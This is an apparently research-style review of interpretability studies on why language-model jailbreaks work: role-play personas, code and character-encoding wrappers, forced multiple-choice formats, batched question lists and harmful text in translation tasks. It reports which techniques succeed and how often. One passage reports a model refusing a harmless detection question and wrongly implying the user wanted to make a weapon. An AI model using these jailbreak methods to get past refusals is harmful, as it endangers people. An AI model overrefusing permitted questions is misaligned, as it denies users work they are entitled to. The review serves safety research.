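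Much of the disagreement between Ball and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues comes from where in the prompt they measured. Ball and colleagues took their harmfulness direction from the marker at the end of the user's message, after the request and any wrapper text. Arditi and colleagues had found that activations at this marker are closely related to refusal, and adding Ball and colleagues' direction also made the models refuse harmless questions. The direction is therefore more like the difference that Chowdhury and colleagues measured at the assistant-start tokens than the one they measured over the request. Both studies found a large drop late in the prompt.

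Ball and colleagues also tried a direction averaged over every token of the instruction. The results were similar, but the drops were smaller in all the models except MPT-7B, where the original drop had been weak. So the change of position may not fully explain the drops, and some jailbreaks may weaken recognition itself. The results of Chua and colleagues, whose tests include persona prompts, also suggest this.

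The size of the drop poorly predicted whether a jailbreak worked. Hiding the request among poetry-writing tasks produced one of the largest drops but succeeded only 30% to 63% of the time. A persona prompt that cast the model as an amoral confidant produced a smaller drop but succeeded on 96.9% of requests in Qwen1.5-14B. If lost recognition were the main cause of their success, the most successful jailbreaks should usually produce the largest drops.

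The same study suggests that role-play shares part of its mechanism with other jailbreaks. For each kind of jailbreak, the researchers computed a vector from the average difference between requests with and without it. Most pairs of vectors had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Subtracting one kind's vector from prompts of other kinds that had succeeded cut their average success rate from 100% to below 14% in every case. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the rate at 57% to 71%, so general disruption explains some, but far from all, of the effect. The shared part could be a loss of the refusal signal, which any successful jailbreak has to cause.

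### Leaving the assistant role

Refusal could fail in role-play because it belongs to the assistant character, which the model stops playing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of three larger models that fits this idea. They computed it by subtracting the average activation across 275 role-played characters from the average during normal assistant behaviour. Steering away from the assistant end of this direction made the models more likely to take on other identities fully. Keeping activations within a normal range along it made the models' behaviour more stable under persona-based jailbreaks.

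This explanation may apply better to fantastical characters than to the wrappers in the main experiment. Lu and colleagues found that roles such as analyst, reviewer and consultant are close to the assistant end, while bards, ghosts and tricksters are far from it. Chowdhury and colleagues' personas are mostly analysts and officers, and the persona alone had little effect. A model could presumably help with a harmful request as a professional analyst without moving far from its usual character.

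*Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026, cited by Chowdhury and colleagues) studies role-play jailbreaks in which a model's reasoning acknowledges a safety risk but its answer is still harmful. A model that writes down the risk has clearly recognized it in some sense, so a complete failure of recognition is unlikely to explain these cases. But the model may have recognized the risk only while reasoning, after the prompt had ended, and text that mentions a risk may not reflect whatever signal controls refusal.

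With the four wrappers, Qwen3 gave harmful help on 91.1% of AdvBench requests and 87.9% of HarmBench requests when its reasoning mode was on, almost the same rates as when it was off.

### Is role-play a conversion failure?

The last of the four premises needed to call this a conversion failure is the best supported. The models refuse a plain request, then give harmful help when the same request is inside the wrapper. Refusals still drop when the system message stays the same. In the main comparison, the lost-refusal group includes every answer that isn't a refusal, even useless ones, but this made little difference where the researchers could check it. In Qwen3, restricting the group to clearly harmful answers changed refusal transfer on AdvBench only from 0.066 to 0.065. However, each result rests on a single reply per prompt.

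There is also good evidence for the first premise, that harm is readable in the nested prompt. When harmful and harmless requests appear in the same role-play wrapper, the difference between them, measured over the request itself, is nearly as large as it is without the wrapper.

It is less certain whether that difference reflects harm or wording. The pairs match in topic and grammatical form, and averaging over the whole request gives its final token less weight than measuring at the last token alone. But nobody independently checked that the harmless counterparts were harmless, and in at least one AdvBench pair the counterpart was harmful. The pairs also don't compare harmless requests that use alarming words with harmful requests in calm language.

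The largest gap in the evidence is whether changing the harm signal changes behaviour. Chowdhury and colleagues made all their edits at the assistant-start tokens, so they didn't test whether the difference in the harm signal over the request affects refusal. The selective edits suggest indirectly that the models keep some information about harm and can use it, at least in Llama and Qwen3.

A direct test would be to strengthen the harmful–harmless difference over the request span, first in plain prompts and then inside the wrapper. If refusal came back inside the wrapper, the modest weakening over the request might matter more than one would expect from a retention score of 0.8.

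## Requests inside code or encoded text

Code and encodings, unlike role-play, change the form of the request itself, so a model may have to work out what the request is before it can recognize any harm. These wrappers provide the main evidence against the idea that a model always recognizes a harmful request, even one it answers. In code-wrapped prompts, Chua and colleagues found almost no harm signal before the reply began and only a moderate one afterwards.

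### Harm and refusal at the end of the prompt

Chua and colleagues took a harm direction from the last token of the user's message and a refusal direction from the template token after it. They used 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat conversations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers, so the researchers compared them at layer 27 of 32. They then measured both signals on three kinds of prompt that had succeeded in getting harmful answers:

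| Prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| Persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewritten request | Negative | Active |
| Code wrapper | Near zero | Suppressed |
| Harmless chat | Inactive | Inactive |

The persona prompts, like the role-play wrappers, fit a conversion failure. The code prompts look more like a recognition failure, because the model's state on them is close to its state on harmless chat. The choice of layer doesn't explain this similarity, since the harm signal for code prompts stays near zero at every layer. The states for code and harmless prompts also overlap in Qwen2.5-7B.

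The results for rewritten requests are less consistent. In one analysis of Qwen, Chua and colleagues describe these prompts as moderately to strongly active on both axes, but in another they report negative harm readings in both models. In Llama, some of the most negative readings come from the first few layers. The model has done little processing of a request's meaning by that point, so part of the reading may reflect wording or punctuation, as in the experiments by Chang and colleagues.

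The position of the measurement also weakens the case that models fail to recognize harm in code. The last token of a code-wrapped message probably belongs to the code, so a measurement there would miss any harm that the model represented only over the tokens of the request, where Chowdhury and colleagues measured it for role-play.

The comparison is also weak because the harmless prompts were ordinary chat, with no harmless requests in the same code wrapper. An activation with almost no component along either direction will be close to the harmless prompts whether the model has classified the request as harmless or the directions don't work on code.

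### Harm in the reply

To look for harm in the reply, Chua and colleagues needed examples of harmful answers, which the model would normally refuse to give. They obtained these by ablating the refusal direction. They then averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of each reply and computed two new directions:

reply harm = harmful answers − harmless answers

reply refusal = refusals − harmful answers

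Each term is the average over one set of replies, and the researchers scaled both directions to length 1.

Along the reply harm direction, answers to persona prompts and rewritten requests were close to harmful replies to plain requests. The model therefore seems to detect harm in its own answer to a rewritten request after failing to detect it in the prompt. Answers to code prompts were also separate from harmless answers, but their harm signal was only moderate.

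The refusal signal also returned strongly in the answers to persona prompts and rewritten requests. Chua and colleagues interpret this as a refusal that comes too late to change the answer. The result is strange, though, because these replies are harmful and the reply refusal direction points away from harmful answers. The plotting method may partly explain it. For each kind of prompt, the researchers used the reply token where the signal peaked, which tends to give high scores.

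The code replies are even harder to interpret. Chua and colleagues report a moderate harm signal in these replies, but elsewhere they describe code prompts as an attack in which the model treats both the prompt and the reply as fully benign. They had no harmless code for comparison, so the moderate signal could come from the code format. It could instead understate the harm, because the direction came from answers in ordinary prose.

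### A single axis from "Sorry" to "Sure"

*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, tested seven kinds of jailbreak on five Llama and Vicuna models. The researchers trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones at the last token of the prompt, then applied them to the jailbreaks. In the first ten or so layers, the probes labelled most jailbreaks safe. In Llama-2-7B, they labelled requests wrapped in code or nested fiction safe in every layer, but labelled rewritten requests harmful by the final layers.

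The finding about code agrees with Chua and colleagues' results, but the finding about rewritten requests seems to contradict them, probably because the probes in *JailbreakScope* mostly measured refusal. When He and colleagues converted the probe directions into words, two of the three kinds of probe gave words such as "Sure" at the safe end and "cannot" or "Sorry" at the harmful end. A probe at the last token can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones by detecting whether the model is about to refuse. Chua and colleagues also found an active refusal signal for rewritten requests, so the two results may be compatible.

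If so, the code result in *JailbreakScope* confirms that code wrappers suppress refusal but adds little evidence that they suppress recognition of harm. He et al. caution that high probe accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the separation when it decides to refuse.

They also looked for attention heads that promote the words at each end of the axis. In Llama-2-7B, one head mainly promoted refusal and another mainly promoted agreement. The table shows their activity, scaled so that 1 is the refusal head's average on harmful prompts and the agreement head's average on harmless ones:

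| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Code wrapper | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Rewritten request | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Across the five models, jailbreaks with safer probe scores also shifted the heads more toward agreement, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the researchers had used the probe directions to choose the words and then used those words to choose the heads.

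### Why does an active refusal signal not stop the answer?

If a model refused whenever its refusal signal passed a threshold, it should refuse the rewritten requests in Chua and colleagues' experiment. These requests also do not fit their summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction in the prompt.

One possible explanation is that a strong refusal signal is outweighed by an even stronger push toward answering. In *JailbreakScope*, the refusal head was as active on rewritten requests as on plain harmful ones, but the agreement head was almost as active as on harmless ones. Deng and colleagues' results on safety heads and continuation heads suggest the same kind of competition.

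The timing of the refusal could also matter. Some replies in *JailbreakScope* began with a refusal but then gave the harmful help. A high refusal signal at the end of the prompt would correctly predict the opening of such a reply, but a judge reading the whole reply would count the jailbreak as successful. Chua and colleagues do not report how many of their successful rewritten requests drew replies that began with a refusal.

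Refusal might also depend on both signals together. Suppose a model refuses when its harm score and refusal score add up to more than 10. It would refuse a plain request with scores of 8 and 8, but not a rewritten request with scores of −4 and 8, even though the refusal score is the same. Adding the harm direction to rewritten prompts would test this. If refusals returned while the refusal score stayed constant, the negative harm score would be part of the reason the model had not refused.

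The refusal reading at layer 27 may also come too late to matter much. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found that part of Llama-3.1-8B's decision was already fixed by layer 16. In that case, the reading could reflect a sensitive topic or a cautious style of reply, while other information determines whether the model answers.

### A word recognized only after the model writes it

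A model can produce a harmful word before it represents that word internally. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used circuit tracing to study an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. This method breaks a model's computation into features and tracks how they influence one another and the next token. The user's prompt hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle and asked for instructions. The model wrote the word and began to answer, then refused in the next sentence.

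The traces suggest that the model did not represent the whole word internally before writing it. Separate groups of features each promoted some of the letters, and together they made the right word the most likely output. The researchers found no features that combined the letters into the word's meaning before the model wrote it, so the model had little opportunity to detect the harm in the prompt.

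Writing the word did not immediately trigger a refusal either. Two features related to harmful requests became active, but only at about 30% and 10% of their peak levels on the plain request. The researchers suspected that the model had represented the weapon without connecting it to the request for instructions. To test this, they activated a feature for the complete request at the token where the model had written the word. This activated harmful-request features and could make the model refuse at once. But the intervention used ten times the level that the feature reached later in the reply, so it is better evidence of what can cause a refusal than of what normally does.

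Once the model had restated the request in its own words, the features for making the weapon were about 80% as active as they were for the plain request, but the model had only about a 5% chance of starting a refusal at that point. It usually finished the sentence and then refused. The example therefore seems to begin as a recognition failure and then briefly become a conversion failure, until the start of a new sentence gives the model an opportunity to refuse.

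This result comes from one prompt, and Anthropic notes that circuit tracing captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts. The model could have represented the hidden word in the part that the method missed.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a related prompt that disguised the same word more simply. The model refused that prompt immediately. It also refused a harmless question about detecting the weapon when the word was disguised in the same way, and wrongly implied that the user wanted to make one. It answered the same question when the word was undisguised. The researchers suggested that the disguise might resemble jailbreaks from the model's training, but they found no direct evidence for this. Although informal, the experiment shows why a refusal alone is poor evidence that a model has understood the harm in a request.

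### What refusal rates miss in encoded prompts

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They gave four models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. In the encoded version, lookalike letters from another alphabet replaced some of the original letters, and a short introduction told the model about the encoding. The researchers also tested the introduction with the original text, to separate its effect from that of the changed letters. The table shows the percentage of harmful and harmless requests that each model refused:

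| Model | Plain: harmful / harmless | Introduction only: harmful / harmless | Encoded: harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 / 10 | 99 / 83 | 98 / 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93 / 11 | 92 / 12 | 88 / 33 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 96 / 16 | 98 / 46 | 93 / 50 |
| Mistral-7B | 37 / 1 | 60 / 12 | 91 / 64 |

A test with only harmful requests would make all four models look safe under the encoding. But Llama refused harmless requests just as often, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. The introduction caused most of this change, even though the text after it was readable. In Qwen, the changed letters caused the problem, and the introduction made almost no difference.

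The judge counted some replies as refusals that only repeated the encoded text or were irrelevant, so the refusal rates include replies that were not real refusals. Excluding the replies that repeated the text hardly changed the difference in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests for this encoding. Llama could restate harmful and harmless requests about equally well, so an inability to read the text doesn't explain its result either. But Mistral could not read a second encoding, based on bold mathematical letters, and the judge counted all of its replies to that encoding as refusals.

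Llama's refusal rates are consistent with two very different internal states. Suppose a model refuses whenever its scores for harm and for suspicious formatting add up to more than 5. If the format alone scores 6, the model refuses every request in that format, whether harmful requests still score 6 for harm and harmless ones 0, or the encoding has reduced all the harm scores to 0. The harm scores still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in the first case but not in the second.

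Zhang and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities with a probe. They fitted a harm direction on plain requests and applied it to encoded ones, where it separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models. They later withdrew the result because the encoded requests were versions of the same items used to fit the direction. If a model can decode a request, its activation may be close to the one for the plain version, so the probe could succeed by matching items it was fitted on.

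When the researchers tested requests they had not used for fitting, the probe's AUC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, depending on the model. Each model's AUC was lower than on new plain requests. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.654, so at the lower end the probe did no better than this baseline. The drop suggests that the encoding weakens the harm representation, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim this, and they leave open whether the information was lost or merely unused.

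Harm can stay detectable in encoded text when a model has learned the encoding. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) applied harm probes trained on the original models to versions fine-tuned to use character-level ciphers. The probes still separated harmful exchanges from harmless ones, with an AUC of about 0.99. Because the probes used the whole exchange, including the reply, the score does not show that the model recognized harm by the end of the prompt.

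### Is it a recognition failure?

Calling a code wrapper's success a conversion failure requires four premises. Only the last, that the model still fails to refuse, has good support. In Chua and colleagues' tests, answers to code prompts had an average harmfulness of 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.69 for Llama-3.1-70B, on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger model is presumably better at reading code, so better comprehension alone does not seem to restore refusal.

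For code prompts, the harm signal was near zero at the last token of the message, so the first premise, that harm is readable in the nested prompt, fails there. A recognition failure is therefore the better explanation for code, but it isn't established, because nobody in these studies measured harm over the request span or restored the missing signal. HARC, the training method that Chua and colleagues built to tie harm to refusal, shifted the internal signals of code prompts much less than those of other jailbreaks, as one would expect if the training had little harm signal to use. Once the reply begins, some harm signal appears and the model continues to answer, so a conversion failure becomes possible. But there were no harmless code replies for comparison, so that signal may reflect the code format rather than harm.

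The hidden-word example has the best causal evidence of a recognition failure, because activating the missing representation could make the model refuse earlier. The encoded prompts don't meet the fourth premise, since the models mostly refused them. Their problem is indiscriminate refusal, and the state of the harm signal during those refusals is unknown.

For a direct test with code, researchers could put matched harmful and harmless requests in the same program, then compare the model's activations over the request and at the end of the message. Wherever the harm signal was missing, they could patch it in from the plain version of the request and see whether refusal returned for the harmful requests but not the harmless ones.

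## Requests inside lists, multiple-choice formats and extra instructions

Putting a harmful request in a list usually leaves it in plain words, as role-play does, but the prompt may also require a fixed answer format, add instructions that conflict with refusing, or surround the harmful text with harmless text. Each of these changes can lower refusal or detection of harm, and they probably don't all work the same way. The best evidence of a conversion failure comes from lists that contain one harmful question among harmless ones.

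### Committing to an answer letter

Epifantsev and colleagues wanted to know why Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refuse multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. They used a tuned lens, a tool that estimates which word the model is leaning towards at each layer. For every layer, the lens learns a matrix A and a vector b that bring the residual stream h close to its final form. It then converts the result into probabilities:

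p = softmax(W · norm(A h + b))

Here W is the matrix that the model itself uses to score possible next words, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

When Llama refuses an open question, its first word is "I" 99.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% for other replies. On open questions, the lens showed that the probability of "I" rose gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25, and rose more for questions Llama usually refused. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while "I" stayed near zero at every layer. The curves looked the same whether or not Llama refused the open version. In Qwen, the correct letter emerged at layers 22 to 25.

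However, the lens could have missed a weak refusal signal. The researchers trained one lens on open prompts and another on multiple-choice prompts, where the model nearly always outputs a letter, so the second lens learned to translate activations mostly into letters.

A refusal direction provides a separate check. Epifantsev and colleagues computed one from prompts in another dataset, by subtracting those the model answered from those it refused. They then measured its cosine similarity with Llama's activations at layer 11:

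| Prompts | Similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |
| Hazardous questions Llama usually refuses, asked openly | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions as multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.03 |

In multiple-choice form, hazardous questions have a cosine similarity to the refusal direction almost as low as that of harmless questions. But cosine similarity also depends on the activation's length, so it can fall even when the component along the refusal direction stays the same. Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and an open question produces the activation (1, 3), with a similarity of 0.32. If the multiple-choice format adds 6 to the second coordinate, the activation becomes (1, 9) and the similarity falls to 0.11, although the refusal component is still 1. Testing harmless questions in the same format would show how much of the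 drop comes from the format alone.

The evidence from Qwen is weak. Its similarities were close to zero in both formats, and it refused so few open questions that the two refused groups contained only 40 and 27 items.

### What removing the letter heads shows

In a causal test, ablating ten of Llama's answer-letter heads raised the probability of the refusal word "I" to only about 0.05 and lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to 0.65. In Qwen, the letter was harder to suppress, and the refusal word did not return.

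Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that the model's fast choice of a letter suppresses refusal, which builds up more slowly. This is hard to accept as the full explanation because the ablated heads are in layers 24 to 31, but similarity to the refusal direction was already low at layer 11, and the letter was already emerging by layer 18. A later layer cannot change what an earlier layer computed from the same prompt, so these heads can't have caused either effect. They probably compete with refusal only near the output.

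Part of the rise in "I" may also occur because probabilities add up to 1. When the correct letter loses 0.12, other words must gain that amount in total, and "I", the refusal word, gained about a third of it. Running the same ablation on harmless multiple-choice questions would show whether "I" gains more when the question is hazardous.

### The instruction matters more than the options

A list of options did not suppress refusal on its own. Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice, and varied the text around them. Without an instruction to give only a letter, the probability of "I", which would begin a refusal, stayed between about 0.34 and 0.52, even when the prompt described the item as multiple choice. Adding that instruction cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about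 0.75. Moving the instruction between the system message and the user's message made no clear difference, and three different wordings had similar effects. Qwen also chose a letter only when given the instruction.

An instruction to answer with one of four letters leaves the model no permitted way to refuse. The model may have represented the harm and followed the instruction anyway, or the instruction may have prevented it from representing the harm at all. The measurements can't distinguish these possibilities because the researchers took them at the end of the prompt. In Llama, they measured similarity to the refusal direction at the marker that closes the user's turn. By then, the activation may mostly reflect the choice of a letter, regardless of what the model represented while processing the question.

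Token order doesn't settle this either, because the instruction always came before the question in these tests and could have changed how the model processed the question. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to measure harm over the question's own tokens, with and without the instruction.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) uses such a design to study a different problem, in which a model accepts a false claim that appears inside a routine task. From 300 false claims, the researchers kept 134 that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when it saw them alone but not inside the task. They recorded activations over the words of the claim and at the last token of the prompt. Recording activations at the same two positions for hazardous questions would show whether the harm signal is missing from the start or disappears before the model answers.

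### When the answer is more than a letter

A single-letter answer gives little harmful help, so the multiple-choice study is weak evidence of a dangerous failure. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a more serious case in *When Choices Become Risks*. They wrote 300 harmful questions, each with four harmful options and no option to decline, and gave them to 14 models in Chinese and English. They did not count an answer that was only a letter as harmful help.

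When the models received only the open question, about 5% of answers on average contained concrete harmful detail, such as workable steps. When the models had to choose an option and explain the choice, the average rose to 53.4% in Chinese and 51.7% in English. The effect varied widely between models. On a broader measure of harmful answers, GPT-5 reached at most 1.7% on the Chinese questions, while DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 72.3%.

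Refusals rose again in many models when the prompt explicitly asked for a procedure. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers to the Chinese questions fell from 78.0% to 6.0%. The questions and options were the same, so Llama could still detect a problem with them. But the request for a procedure may have supplied some of the evidence of harm, so the drop doesn't show that Llama had detected the problem in the earlier format.

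Adding an option to refuse brought harmful answers close to zero in several of the stronger models. This fits the idea that models give harmful answers to multiple-choice questions partly because they have no option to refuse, although the added option is also a cue that refusing might be the right answer.

Researchers often score the formats differently, which further complicates comparisons between them. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested models on matched items from BBQ, a test of social bias, and found that they gave safe answers 94.3% of the time in multiple-choice form and 99.2% in open form. Gringras scored the multiple-choice answers with a fixed key and the open answers with a language model, so part of the gap may come from the scoring. Epifantsev and colleagues checked only the most likely next token for multiple choice, but searched open replies of up to 256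 tokens for refusal phrases.

### Neutral instructions

*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (2026) reports that adding neutral instructions to harmful requests made models of different types and sizes less likely to refuse. In Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers computed differences in means related to refusal, harm and instructions, and found that the information about harm and instructions partly overlapped.

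The researchers then tried to use steering to restore refusal when the extra instructions were present. A refusal vector computed from prompts without those instructions was not enough, but vectors related to the instructions, and not to refusal, did restore it.

Competition between refusing and following instructions could explain this. Suppose a model's state has one number for refusal and another for instructions, and the model refuses when the first is larger. A plain harmful request produces (3, 0), so the model refuses. With extra instructions, the state is (2, 6), and the model complies. Adding the plain refusal vector, (3, 0), gives (5, 6), so the model still complies. Removing the instruction component from (2, 6) instead gives (2, 0), and the model refuses even though its refusal number is still 2.

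The paper also reports evidence for another explanation, that neutral instructions change the geometry of refusal. If refusal depends on a different direction when the instructions are present, the original vector points in the wrong direction. Stronger steering could help distinguish the two explanations. In the example above, doubling the refusal vector gives (8, 6) and restores refusal, but if the direction has changed, extra strength should help much less. This test would also need random vectors of the same size as a control.

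Neither explanation requires the model to have lost information about harm. If the instruction vectors in Qwen3-1.7B restore refusal mainly on harmful requests, as one of Chowdhury and colleagues' edits did for role-play in Llama, that would be good evidence of a conversion failure. If they raise refusals of harmless requests just as much, they could just be making the model more likely to refuse any request.

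Harm is also harder to measure where it shares a direction with instructions, because adding an instruction can shift the harm score without changing the model's assessment of the request.

### Harmful text among harmless text

Dilution means that harmful text becomes harder to notice as more harmless text surrounds it. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested for this effect with numbered lists of sentences, mostly from social media. They asked Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to give the numbers of the sentences that were toxic, offensive or hateful.

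When the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences and their answers became less precise. Yet the number of sentences they marked as harmful stayed close to the true number. The models seemed to estimate the amount of harmful text reasonably well but often picked the wrong sentences. Part of the difficulty may therefore be in locating the harmful sentences and reporting their numbers correctly, rather than in recognizing harmful language.

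When Llama judged comments one at a time, it found 98% of the toxic ones, but only 28% of the comments it marked as toxic really were. Its high detection rate came partly from marking too many comments as toxic. In a longer list, it became more selective and missed more toxic comments.

These tests measure detection, not refusal. The models were explicitly told to look for harm, and the harmful sentences were mostly insults and hateful statements, not requests for help. A model could miss a hateful sentence in these tests but still refuse a dangerous request, or it could identify harm when asked but still assist with it in another task. Dilution can also affect software that checks prompts before they reach a model, including detectors that average over tokens. In *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the moderation model Llama Guard 4 flagged 92% of harmful questions on their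 own but only 27% when each was in a list of nine questions.

### One harmful question among harmless ones

Kim and colleagues also measured refusal and internal signals in lists of this kind. Users sometimes put several questions into one prompt to reduce costs, a practice known as batch prompting. The researchers placed one harmful question from JailbreakBench among 11 harmless questions, mostly school mathematics. Their prompts also included instructions that discouraged refusals and warnings, so they tested the same instructions with the harmful question alone. The table shows how often the models gave harmful help:

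| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4-14B | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question alone | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alone, with the instructions | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| In a list, with the instructions | 55% | 65% | 52% | 66% |

The instructions had almost no effect on a single question, so they can't explain the result by themselves. But the comparison doesn't include a list without the instructions. The list alone might cause the failure, or it might do so only in combination with the instructions, as the parts of the role-play wrappers did.

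The number of tasks in a prompt may matter more than the amount of text. When Kim and colleagues kept 12 questions in the list and added unrelated text to lengthen the prompt from 936 to 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful help fell only from 82% to 79%. The same could be true of the detection tests of Ghorbanpour and Fraser, where every added sentence was another item for the model to judge.

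To see where the harm signal weakened, Kim and colleagues trained two probes on Llama's activations at layer 17. Both learned to separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones. One read the last token of the harmful question and the other read the last token of the whole prompt. At the question, the average score was 0.907 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). At the end of the prompt, it fell as the list grew:

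| Questions in the list | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score at the end of the prompt | 0.846 | 0.669 | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.171 |

Similarity to a refusal direction also fell as lists got longer. This resembles the drop that Chowdhury and colleagues found in role-play between the request and the assistant-start tokens.

Attention could produce this dilution in a simple way. An attention head adds up information from earlier tokens, with weights that sum to 1:

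output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Suppose an attention head attends equally to each question in a prompt. If one question contributes a harm signal of 1 and the others contribute 0, the head's output carries a signal of 0.5 with two questions and 0.1 with ten. Real heads don't attend equally, so a head that focused on harmful text could avoid this loss.

Kim and colleagues found that the model attended more to the harmful question when it gave harmful help than when it didn't, and concluded that distraction does not explain the failure. But they measured attention while the model was writing the harmful answer. A model has to attend to a question to answer it, so the result tells us little about attention at the end of the prompt.

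### Why the two probe readings are hard to compare

The high reading at the harmful question is partly guaranteed, because that question came second in the main tests on Llama, and the harmless questions after it, nearly all of them, could not affect its activations. The reading suggests that the opening instructions and the first question left the signal largely intact. But the most useful control, a harmless question in the same position, is missing. Without it, a high score in an unfamiliar format may mean little, as with Yeo and colleagues' probe on jailbreaks. The probe's training data also came from two different datasets, and it may have learned differences in wording or punctuation between them.

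The low reading at the end of the prompt is ambiguous for another reason. The ideal response to a mixed list answers the harmless questions and refuses only the harmful one, so if the first question is about mathematics, the reply should begin with a mathematical answer. We would therefore expect a weak refusal signal before the first word even from a model that goes on to refuse the second question. The decision about each question may come when the reply reaches it. Comparing lists where the model refused the harmful question with lists where it answered would show whether the score at the end of the prompt predicts the outcome.

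The effect of position is indirect evidence that models can recognize a harmful request and still fail to refuse it. In lists of seven questions, Llama gave harmful help 41% to 48% of the time when the harmful question was first, second or fourth, but only 5% when it was last. Ghorbanpour and Fraser, however, found that Llama-3-8B detected harmful sentences most reliably near the beginning. If models gave harmful answers mainly because they failed to recognize the harm, we would expect them to refuse most often where they detect it best. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and Kim and colleagues believe that a late position makes the harm easier to recognize.

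Qwen3-8B gave harmful help in 65% of cases with reasoning on and 82% with it off. In one example from Kim and colleagues, the model identified the harmful question as unsafe in its reasoning and considered refusing it, but its final answer still contained harmful help. That reply is hard to explain as a failure to recognize harm, although a single example can't show how common such cases are.

The failure may also reflect what training rewards. Kim and colleagues scored different replies with four public reward models, a type of model whose scores can guide a chat model's training. As lists grew longer, the scoring advantage for refusal shrank, and eventually a reply that answered everything scored higher than one that refused everything. If the target models were trained on similar scores, they could detect the harmful question and still have a strong tendency to complete the list. But these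 four reward models were not used to train the target models.

### The four premises and the missing experiment

The case for a conversion failure is uneven across the three effects:

| Premise | Answer format | Neutral instructions | Harmful question in a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is readable in the nested prompt | Not tested at the question | Some evidence in one small model | Yes, but without a harmless control |
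| The reading tracks harm and not wording | Not tested | Uncertain, because harm and instructions overlap | Uncertain |
| Changing the harm signal changes refusal | Not tested | Not established | Not tested |
| The model still fails to refuse | Yes, though a letter gives little help | Yes | Yes, in complete replies |

None of these studies tested whether changing the harm signal in a list makes the model refuse the harmful question again. A direct test would use pairs of lists that are identical except for one question, which is harmful in one list and harmless but closely matched in the other. Researchers would measure the difference between the two lists over that question, at the end of the prompt, and just before the model starts answering that question.

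Researchers could then patch in the harm signal from the same question asked alone, first over the question's tokens and then at each later point. If the signal over the question was weak and restoring it brought refusal back, the fault would lie in recognizing the harm. If that signal was intact and only the later patches brought refusal back, the fault would lie in converting recognition into refusal. Patches from harmless questions would serve as a control.

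The test should also vary the number of questions while keeping the prompt the same length, and include versions with and without extra instructions and a fixed answer format. Judges would need to score each answer in the list separately. Otherwise, a patch that made the model refuse the whole list would look like a success, even though it also blocked every harmless answer.

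## Harmful material inside harmless tasks and tool calls

Translating an extremist pamphlet is a harmless task, but a faithful translation contains harmful text, and people disagree about whether a model should refuse. A model should clearly refuse when a user tells it to commit a crime using email and database tools, where it would be carrying out the crime instead of explaining how. The evidence suggests that models still recognize the harm in such requests but need a stronger signal of it before they refuse.

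### Harmless tasks applied to harmful text

Chu and colleagues classify a task as harmful or harmless by its instruction alone, whatever text the user supplies. They had an uncensored model write their harmful passages and kept those that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. They combined every passage with each of nine harmless tasks, then used the same classifier to judge the responses. These are the averages over the nine models:

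| What the task draws on | Responses classified as harmful |
|---|---|
| Mostly the supplied text | Translation 51.2%, summarising 40.0%, polishing 31.9% |
| The supplied text and the model's own knowledge | Explanation 35.2%, story writing 32.5%, extension 26.8% |
| Mostly the model's own knowledge | Dissemination 14.5%, style writing 9.5%, topic writing 7.1% |

A passage of graphic violence led to harmful responses on an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks, a sexual passage on 3.5, and a hateful one on 0.9. Llama 3 had the lowest overall rate of harmful responses, at 4.3%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo the highest, at 44.8%. Several of the models were already old, but newer ones did not always do better. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 35.5%, compared with 21.7% for GPT-4 Turbo.

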